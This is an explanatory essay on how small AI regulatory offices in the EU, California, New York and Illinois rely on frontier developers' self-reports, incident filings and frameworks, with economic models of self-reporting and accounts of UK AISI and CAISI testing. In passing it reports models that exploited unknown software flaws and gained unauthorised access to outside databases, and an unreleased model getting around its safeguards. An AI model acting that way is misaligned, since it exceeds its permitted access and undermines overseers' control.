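# How AI Regulators with Small Staffs Rely on Developers' Own Reports and Registration

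## What frontier AI developers must file, and with whom

Frontier models are among the most capable general AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies build them, and most of what governments know about these models comes from those companies. Anyone can question a model once it is on sale, but it is much harder for outsiders to learn how the training went, what the developer found in safety tests, which unreleased models its staff already use, or what has gone wrong with them. The evidence for this is mainly in the developer's own records.

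The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require developers to hand over some of this information. Legislators openly acknowledged that government depends on developers for it. The opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describe "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures by frontier developers" as necessary for the government and the public to have timely and accurate information. Cal OES, California's emergency agency, gives nearly the same reason in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where it receives reports. California's legislature went a little further, writing in findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

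The offices that receive these filings therefore start from the companies' own accounts. They must work out how far they can rely on those accounts, and what else they need in order to notice when a report is wrong or a required report is missing.

### The kinds of filing

The simplest filing is registration, in which a developer states that it exists and who answers for it. New York's version, the disclosure statement, gives the company's trading names, addresses, larger owners and three people whom officials can contact, but nothing about what its models can do. The EU requires a filing about individual models. Under Article 52(1) of its AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that this class includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations.

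A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. California law requires it to cover ten subjects, according to the statute text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, the mitigations that apply above them, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law leaves the developer to choose the capability thresholds, then requires it to comply with its own framework. This gives the regulator a company-written standard for judging the developer's later conduct.

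*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' frameworks as identical, which is nearly right. California asks how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York asks for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it, so a New York official has slightly stronger grounds to object to a vague framework.

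European frameworks have to include more. Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories have to provide risk tiers, the criteria by which they judge a risk acceptable, and estimates of when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has yet reached. No state law requires such a forecast, and it may be the most useful part of the document for an office that wants to know what is coming next year.

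In the three states, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including that of its affiliates, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A regulator can then compare what the company did for this model with what it promised in its framework. The report adds little paperwork because a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model, satisfies the law if it has the right contents. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow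 and keep the full version for five years.

In Europe, the equivalent document is the Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories of the Code send it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, before they place a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and the provider's process for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Receiving the report before launch gives the AI Office an advantage over Californian officials, who may first see a transparency report on launch day, when the public does.

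Incident reports are meant to warn the regulator that something has already gone wrong, and each law has its own definition of what counts as an incident. The reporting forms in the three states need to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the event had to do with internal use of a model. An office can learn from this that there is a problem, but probably not much about its cause. The EU's Code requires more. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories must track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, report it, and take corrective action. The Code's rationale is that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time a company realises that an incident has occurred. The Code also states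 that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably to give company lawyers less reason to withhold or delay it. The Commission issued a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The confidential summary of risk from internal use is the least familiar of the filings and arguably the most important. A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which the New York and Illinois statutes define as making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use its most capable model in-house for months to write code and do research without owing a transparency report. To cover that gap, large frontier developers send the state a summary of internal-use risk every three months or on another schedule.

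For this filing, the statute requires only "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local news report from WRFA, overstates the requirement by describing the filings as "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks". The developer decides how to test the model, carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and the state sees only the summary.

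### The four regimes and their deadlines

The state laws share two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and the $500 million revenue threshold separates large frontier developers from smaller ones. Smaller frontier developers still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

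The state deadlines below come from the statutes: the RAISE Act as New York amended it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the two sections of California's code that Counsel Stack reproduces. The EU incident deadlines and starting dates come from law firm summaries, the former from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the latter from Wilson Sonsini (2026).

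| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | As in California | As in California |
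| Who receives filings | AI Office | Cal OES | DIGIT | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General also receives incident reports |
| Registration | Notice to the Commission under Article 52(1) | None | Large developers: every two years, or sooner after a transfer of ownership or material change | Large developers: every year, or sooner on the same grounds |
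| Framework | Final version within four weeks of the Article 52(1) notice and at least two weeks before market release; notice to the AI Office | Large developers: on their own website; yearly review; material changes public within 30 days | As in California | As in California, from January 1, 2028 |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office before market release | On the developer's website, before or at deployment | As in California | As in California |
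| Incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate rule in the sources for the two deadlines above | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | As in California | As in California |
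| Internal-use summary | No separate quarterly summary; the framework takes in models under development and in use | Large developers: every three months, or another reasonable schedule of their own | Large developers: every three months, or another schedule that DIGIT agrees to | Large developers: every three months, or another schedule that the agency agrees to |

California gives developers fifteen days to report an incident, counted from its discovery. New York gives them seventy-two hours, counted from when they determine that an incident occurred or have learned enough to reasonably believe that one did, so the National Law Review (2026) warns companies not to assume that they can finish an investigation before reporting. In all three states, the deadline depends on when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor internal monitoring may find out late and still report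 on time.

The 24-hour rule requires the developer to report to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police or a public safety agency, which may not be the office that handles AI filings. The law firm Wiley reads the New York law as still requiring a report to the state's AI office within 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

California developers must report on internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing. In New York, a developer must request a different schedule, and the office must agree to it. The New York regulator has since told developers to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

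Illinois phases in its duties, with registration starting on January 1, 2027, and the framework and yearly audit on January 1, 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a trade news report, describes the Illinois law as taking effect at the start of 2027 and adding independent audits, which is correct for the law as a whole but a year early for the audits. The statute sets no later date for the transparency report, so that duty also starts in 2027, even though a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. During 2027, Illinois will in practice rely on frameworks that California and New York require.

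The EU column mixes binding law with a voluntary code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties that Article 55(1) of the Act places on all providers of the most advanced models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risk, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Code sets out one way to meet these duties, and providers that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Providers that don't sign must prove compliance some other way. Only signatories commit to the two-day and five-day limits. Models that reached the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

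### The offices on the receiving end

The AI Office has the widest role of the four recipients. During its first year of supervising these models, it mostly supported implementation, received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines, though Wilson Sonsini reports that the office still prefers to start with dialogue.

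The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is an emergency agency that took on AI reports as an extra duty. Its page lists only critical safety incidents and internal-use summaries as submissions through its portal. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and the sections of the law that set out these duties do not require them to send the agency copies. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

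New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within its Department of Financial Services, to handle these filings. DIGIT charges large frontier developers a share of its running costs and can write rules that add reporting duties. The governor announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, and the state has since opened the portal through which developers register. A new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review the companies' frameworks. In Illinois, filings go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures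 Act (SB0315)*.

The public will see little of what developers file. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, and each instead requires an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's reports begin on January 1, 2027, New York's begin a year later, and the first from Illinois is due by January 1, 2029. The secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of how a model's safeguards failed could help someone repeat the failure. But it also means that a researcher or former employee who knows about an incident cannot look up whether the company reported it.

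As of December 2026, no US federal law requires frontier developers to report safety incidents or file safety documents. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. Each state law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer can then comply by following the federal rules. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

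The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, under agreements that companies enter voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with well-regarded technical staff but no regulatory powers, also relies on voluntary cooperation. The chairs of the EU Code held up its recruitment as a model for Brussels, while remarking that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Either body may learn things about a model that no filing contains, but a developer can refuse to work with either without breaking any reporting law.

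Some offices hold legal rights to information, while other government bodies have the most practice at testing models. People who study this arrangement disagree about how regulators should get and check information. Some would build on developers' reports, because the companies have the information and legally requiring them to report it truthfully is an inexpensive way to get it. Others would give regulators their own testers and inspectors, because they think an office that cannot examine a model cannot reliably tell whether a report is honest. A third option is to leave most of the checking to outside auditors, who could bring expertise that a small public office would struggle to hire.

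## The case for relying on developers' own reports

One reason to build oversight on developers' reports is that officials would find it hard to discover independently what a company already knows. They would need access to the model, a lot of computing time and colleagues with rare skills, and would probably still have to ask the company what some of the results meant.

### Collecting evidence before writing detailed rules

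The most influential statement of this view is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked a group of academics and policy experts for an alternative to SB 1047, which he vetoed in September 2024. Critics of the bill objected to its new liability for harms from AI and its requirement that developers build in a way to shut their models down. The report recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify", in which developers contribute their expertise and disclose what they know, and the state makes sure that others can check their claims, for instance by protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers.

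The report's main argument comes from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which described policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for strong evidence could have no time to respond to a sudden jump in capabilities. Mandatory disclosure seems worth having either way. If the models prove fairly harmless, developers have lost some time to paperwork, but if they prove dangerous, the state learns of it sooner and has a better idea of which rules to write.

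Legislators have already had trouble with one of the simplest rules, which decides what models a law covers. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, points out that the efficiency of AI algorithms has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match one of today's 10^26-operation models in four years with about an eighth of the training compute, putting it well below California's threshold. The legislature can update a number with a short amendment, but it would have a harder time keeping a long list of required tests and safeguards up to date.

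Developers already publish a good deal voluntarily, but the gaps in what they disclose are a reason to require reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 31 percent for how they reduce risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use.

The California group also looked at older industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain or speculative. The group took care not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. Still, the best early evidence of a danger may be in a company's files, and the public may not see it for decades unless the law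 requires disclosure. The examples also count against relying on reports alone, because the companies that held the evidence misdescribed it.

Relying on developers' reports is practical for a small office because it costs less. Developers already produce much of the information for their own use. Incident reporting burdens them only when there is an incident, and the government mostly waits for reports to arrive. The government can also learn of harms that nobody thought to look for, because a law can define an incident by its results, such as a death or damage to property, without listing every way a model might cause them.

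Reading and investigating the reports can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would cost billions of dollars over ten years. That scheme covers critical infrastructure across the United States, whereas the AI laws cover a handful of companies, so an AI office should spend far less, though it still needs people who can tell which reports matter.

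A year after SB 53 became law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) updated the argument in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. By then they could cite models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. They present SB 53 as a first step that will supply evidence for later policy, and they want California to become better able to evaluate models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

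The two reports that make this argument share contributors, so the second is weak evidence of independent support for the first. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one. Some contributors now work at the regulator or at companies it oversees. Cuéllar is at Anthropic; Michael Chen, another of the Carnegie report's writers, is at Cal OES; and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report but was not an author, is at OpenAI. All three finished their work on that report in earlier jobs, so their moves don't show that an employer shaped it.

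The Reason Foundation, by contrast, favors disclosure because it leaves companies room to experiment. It praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. Bommasani and colleagues argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do, and they want policymakers to use modelling and adversarial testing as well as records of past harm. This disagreement would matter if a developer's quarterly summary contained an alarming test result but nobody had yet been hurt. The state could act on the result under Bommasani and colleagues' reasoning, but it would wait under a strict reading of the Reason Foundation's.

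Even the Reason Foundation worries that the filings will become a formality. Large developers must send a summary every quarter whether or not anything has changed, and the foundation fears "bureaucratic sludge" unless Cal OES analyses the summaries and shares what it learns. If the filings do become a formality, it expects legislators to turn to stricter regulation.

A weak first law could also get in the way of a stronger second one, as in the California report's history of tobacco. In 1966 the first federal rules required a single cautious line on cigarette packets, which the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger warning. Weak federal regulation later overrode tougher efforts by the states. Anyone who wants disclosure now and better rules later should therefore be able to say what would bring about the later rules. California has a partial answer. Every year from 2027, its Department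 of Technology must report on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. That review concerns whom the law covers, so any pressure to strengthen developers' duties would have to come from elsewhere.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

In a frontier AI framework, a developer writes the standard for its own conduct. The need for information doesn't explain why a state would allow this. The classic defence of the idea is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described what they called enforced self-regulation.

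Under their scheme, a company drafts rules to fit its own operations, and the regulator either approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company's own compliance staff enforce the rules day to day, and the regulator checks that they do. The state can punish the company for breaking these rules just as if the state had written them.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that such rules would suit each company better than general ones and that companies could revise them faster as their business changed. They also expected managers to be more committed to rules they had written themselves. The scheme included a pyramid of sanctions, so it did not depend on companies being good. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if a company keeps failing to comply, moves up through warnings and civil penalties to criminal prosecution and finally the loss of its licence. Companies that know about the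 severest sanctions usually cooperate at the early stages, which lets a small staff concentrate on the ones that don't.

SB 53 contains part of this design. It binds developers to their own frameworks and, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), lets them choose their standards and methods. But no California official has to approve the frameworks. No state licenses frontier developers either, so there is no licence to revoke.

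Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator would return a vague set of rules. California doesn't require approval, which changes the incentives. A company that writes vague rules can hardly break them, while a competitor that writes strict ones takes on more legal risk.

Bommasani and colleagues hope that if everyone can read the disclosures and outsiders can verify them, poor practice will attract scrutiny and developers will have a reason to compete on safety, which they call a "race to the top". That is plausible for things that a journalist or customer can easily compare, such as whether a company used outside testers. It is less convincing for technical thresholds, because it may take an expert to see that a company has set one so high that no model will ever reach it. New York's plan to have a research centre help DIGIT review the frameworks should make such thresholds easier to spot, although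 reviewing a framework does not in itself give DIGIT the power to refuse it.

### Why a company would report against itself

A reporting law requires companies to hand over evidence that could embarrass them or get them fined. Economists have worked out when a purely self-interested company would do so. Arun Malik published an analysis for pollution control in 1993. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) reached their results independently, using a more general model of harmful acts, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

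Suppose that a company knows it has had an incident that it must report. If it conceals the incident, there is a probability *p* that the regulator finds out by other means and imposes a fine *F*. Concealment therefore costs *pF* on average. If the company reports, it pays a smaller sanction *R* for certain. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average cost, reports if

*R* ≤ *pF*.

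Let *F* be $1 million, the most that California can fine a large developer per violation. With *p* = 0.10, concealment costs the company $100,000 on average, so it will report if the sanction for reporting is no more than $100,000, a discount of at least 90 percent. (A risk-averse company would accept a somewhat higher sanction to avoid the uncertainty.) Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were frequently too small, given how often people who don't report escape punishment.

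Even a discount that large does not weaken deterrence if the regulator sets *R* equal to *pF*. A company decides how careful to be by considering what an incident would cost it. With self-reporting, it pays $100,000 for certain instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine. The average cost is the same, so a risk-neutral company takes the same amount of care.

Self-reporting also reduces the regulator's work, because it doesn't need to inspect companies that have already reported an incident. Imagine 100 companies, 20 of which have had an incident, and a regulator that inspects each company with a probability of 10 percent. Without self-reporting, it carries out 10 inspections on average and discovers about two of the incidents. With self-reporting, the 20 companies report their incidents and the regulator inspects 10 percent of the other 80, so it carries out 8 inspections and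 knows about all 20 incidents. More generally, Kaplow and Shavell proved that for any enforcement scheme that uses such inspections, there is a scheme with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost.

The saving can disappear if reports are expensive to process, since the regulator must handle every report but would have inspected only some of the companies. This is unlikely with AI, because reading a short statement costs much less than examining a frontier model. Either way, the larger gain is learning about the 18 incidents that the regulator would otherwise have missed, particularly if early notice lets somebody limit the damage.

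This works only if the 80 silent companies still face inspection, because the other 20 came forward to avoid the risk of being caught. Suppose the office loses half its inspectors and *p* falls to 0.05. Concealment now costs only $50,000 on average. If the sanction for reporting is still $100,000, every company that knows of an incident does better by hiding it. The regulator could reduce the sanction to $50,000 and companies would report again, but an incident would cost them half as much, so they would have less reason to prevent one.

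The other remedy is a higher fine. With *F* at $2 million, a 5 percent chance of detection again gives concealment an expected cost of $100,000. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the fine for concealment should be as high as the company can pay, so that the regulator can inspect less often. In theory, an office with very few staff could rely on this approach if the law allowed enormous fines. It would still need some chance of detecting concealment, because otherwise the expected fine would be zero.

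The chance of detection also depends on how good the inspectors are. Kaplow and Shavell allow for inspections that miss incidents. If officials visit one company in ten but find only half of the hidden incidents, the chance of detection falls from 10 percent to 5, the same drop that losing half the staff would cause.

Reporting usually costs a company more than the official sanction. There may be bad publicity, legal bills and worried customers. Kaplow and Shavell's model has no such private cost, but it is easy to add one. Call it *C*, and the company now reports only if

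*R* + *C* ≤ *pF*.

The table gives the largest sanction *R* at which the company would still report when the fine for concealment is $1 million.

| Detection probability | *C* = $0 | *C* = $40,000 | *C* = $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.10 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| *p* = 0.05 | $50,000 | $10,000 | Stays silent even if *R* = $0 |

In the bottom right-hand case, the regulator could waive the entire penalty and still receive no reports. With *C* at $80,000, reporting is worthwhile for a developer, even with a full waiver, only if the probability of detection is at least 8 percent.

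Some details of the AI laws make sense in these terms. The states exempt incident reports from public records laws, which reduces *C*, and the EU Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing should do the same. California fines large developers for failures such as not reporting or making false statements, but not for an incident alone, so *R* is close to zero unless the report reveals another breach, such as a failure to follow the company's own framework.

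Exposure would bring bad publicity too, and probably more of it. If a scandal over a hidden incident would cost the company $5 million in lost business on top of the $1 million fine, even a 5 percent chance of detection makes concealment cost $300,000 on average. For companies of this size, fear of a scandal may be the best reason to expect honest reports, though that fear also depends on how likely they are to be caught.

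Employees, outside researchers and victims can report faults, so detection doesn't depend only on inspectors. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. For an office with few inspectors, such people may be the main source of detection, but they will notice some failures more readily than others. Thousands of customers may notice when a public chatbot fails, but perhaps only a few employees will know that an unreleased model got around its safeguards. A developer that knows its own chance of being caught is low may act on that, whatever the average is across the industry.

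Self-reporting therefore lets a regulator manage with fewer inspectors, but it only works if someone can detect what companies don't report. If a budget cut removes inspectors and nobody else takes over their work, the regulator receives fewer reports as well as doing fewer inspections. It may not realize that companies are hiding more, because the number of reports also falls when companies have fewer incidents.

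### The incentive not to look

The calculation above assumes that the company knows about the incident. If the duty to report begins only when the company learns of an incident, the company can avoid that duty by never finding out.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that making companies more liable for their employees' crimes can lead them to police their staff less. Policing prevents some crimes, but it also uncovers evidence that prosecutors can use against the company. Pfaff and Sanchirico took up the environmental version of this problem in a 2000 article and again in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). The argument they examine is that companies can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but hold back for fear of what they might find. To counter this, the US Environmental Protection Agency lowers fines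 for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they discover themselves, but Pfaff and Sanchirico doubted that the policy had led companies to disclose many serious violations.

Suppose it costs a developer $200,000 a year to run the monitoring that would reveal an incident, and reporting an incident costs it $40,000 in bad publicity and nothing in sanctions. With *F* at $1 million and *p* at 0.10, a developer that knows of an incident will report it, since concealment would cost $100,000 on average. But a developer that never looks saves both the $200,000 and the $40,000. If the regulator later discovers the incident, the developer can truthfully say it did not know, so a higher fine for concealment doesn't help.

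A developer might keep logs only briefly, or run safety tests that are too easy to turn up anything. The filing on internal use has the same weakness, since a developer that assesses little has little to summarise. New York's "reasonable belief" trigger makes it harder to delay an obvious conclusion, but a company that never gathered the facts can still avoid meeting it.

Developers have their own reasons to look for problems. They want to know if someone is stealing their model weights, and a model that misbehaves may lose them customers. They are therefore unlikely to avoid monitoring altogether. They are more tempted to skip extra monitoring that would bring little commercial benefit and mostly produce things to report to the government.

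The usual reply is that the law can require monitoring. A developer that fails to monitor then breaks the law whether or not anything has gone wrong, and can no longer use ignorance as a defence. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can report an event accurately only if they are equipped to monitor for it. Signatories to the EU's Code agree to tracking and documentation, which is a step towards such a requirement.

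A duty to monitor needs enforcement too. If a developer in the example has a one-in-four chance of an incident each year, monitoring costs it $200,000 plus an average of $10,000 for the reports that follow. With a $1 million fine for failing to monitor, the regulator would need at least a 21 percent chance of catching a developer that doesn't. That is about twice the chance needed to enforce reporting, but a lack of monitoring is much easier to find than a hidden incident. An official can ask to see the system, its logs and the names of the people who read them. Judging the quality of the monitoring is harder and takes someone who knows what a good system would have caught.

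## The case for regulators that test and inspect for themselves

Supporters of giving regulators their own testers and inspectors think people learn to recognize good monitoring and good safety tests mostly by doing the work. An office that has never tested a frontier model can check that a report arrived on time and covers the required subjects, but it will struggle to judge the quality of the contents.

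### Telling a good report from a bad one

Suppose two developers each report on whether their newest model can carry out some dangerous task. The first developer tried the task 20 times, and the model failed every time. The second tried it 500 times, and the model succeeded in 40. An official who can't judge the tests will probably worry about the second model. But a model with the second one's 8 percent success rate would fail 20 times in a row nearly one time in five, so the two models may well be equally capable. An 8 percent success rate isn't reassuring either, since someone who could try 50 times would have about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

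If the office then sends all its difficult questions to the second developer, both companies learn that light testing causes less trouble. Neither report is false, so a fine for false statements doesn't help. This seems to me the best argument for expertise inside government, because without it a reporting law can favour the company that tests least.

An official could learn to ask about the number of attempts without running a test, but other choices are harder to spot. In the spring of 2026 UK AISI, Britain's testing body, measured how well models performed on cybersecurity tasks while capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The cap made models easier to compare, but the scores understated what they could do. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI had used up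 to 100 million tokens in other experiments and thought that newer models would gain most from a larger allowance. A developer could set a low cap, report the score truthfully and still give a misleading picture of the model.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, raise a similar problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of one that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Someone who has run such tests would know to ask the company for a record of every step.

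Public testers can also produce their own evidence. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its cybersecurity capabilities, some people dismissed the warning as marketing. AISI tested the model and found a real improvement over earlier ones, which broadly supported the company's claim. Confirming a warning like this is as useful to a government as catching a company that understates a danger. Officials who can't tell whether a company's claims are accurate may restrict a harmless model or ignore a dangerous one.

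To find out whether a developer kept quiet about a recent incident, the government needs inspectors who can read logs and interview staff, because testing the model won't reveal it. The public bodies with the most experience of frontier models mainly do testing rather than inspection.

### Where the experts would work

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency. It borrows the idea of technical debt from software, where programmers save time with sloppy fixes that make every later feature harder to add. It argues that governments run up "regulatory debt" when they handle a new technology with laws written for other purposes. It also criticizes the state reporting laws and recent federal measures because they are designed to add to a working system of regulation, run by a public body with deep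 technical and legal expertise, and the United States has no such system.

The proposed agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, but it would also promote competition and protect people's data. That breadth is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants competent testers soon. Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves write that Congress has spent decades passing narrow privacy laws instead of a comprehensive one. A testing unit could be set up before Congress settles questions of privacy and competition.

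The case for a permanent regulator is stronger. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. A permanent agency with published rules would have had to explain what evidence justified the restrictions and what had changed when it lifted them.

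The EU's AI Office is a permanent body with the legal right to evaluate models and to appoint outside experts to do it, but it has difficulty finding enough people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the office can't count on contractors to fill the gap. However, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most of the staff in the office's AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

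### The records of UK AISI and CAISI

Britain and the United States have had public AI testers, UK AISI and CAISI respectively, for about three years. Both depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, but they have fared very differently.

OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. These documents can also serve as transparency reports under the state laws, so AISI, a British institute with no regulatory powers, is already improving the information that Californian officials receive.

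The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI. A company decides what goes into its model card, and CAISI concentrates on national security, where it may have good reasons to pass on findings privately. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as widely thought to be among the strongest technical people in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. AISI has six to eight times CAISI's funding, depending on how one counts CAISI's temporary money. AISI also had more freedom in how it was set up. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that its chair, Ian Hogarth, credits its escape from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy.

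AISI seems to have more influence inside government as well. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. At the start of December 2026, it published worrying results from a test of two OpenAI models. The day before publication, the prime minister called for a clear line to keep humans in control of AI, and he had already seen the results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The findings therefore reached someone with the power to act on them, though this doesn't prove that the test changed his mind.

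The December test also showed how quickly a tester's equipment can go out of date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network for models to attack, and a model got through it on the first attempt. The result did not directly show what a member of the public could do with the released product, because the simulation had no human defenders and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. OpenAI pointed out that it had released the model with stricter protections. Officials need to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and one test rarely shows both.

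CAISI had a bad year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the government restricted Anthropic's models. CAISI appears to have tested the model at issue only days earlier, and its next head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Even so, Transformer found that CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in that decision and in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Political advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more say.

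The same month, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November, Fall had resigned. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre had also replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence", becoming CAISSI.

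Critics fear that CAISI's closer relationship with the White House will let political staff alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the centre will gain prominence, and maybe money, from being nearer to the president. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell who is right. Car buyers can compare manufacturers' claims with the crash-test results that a federal agency publishes, but nobody can currently make a similar comparison using CAISI's work on frontier models.

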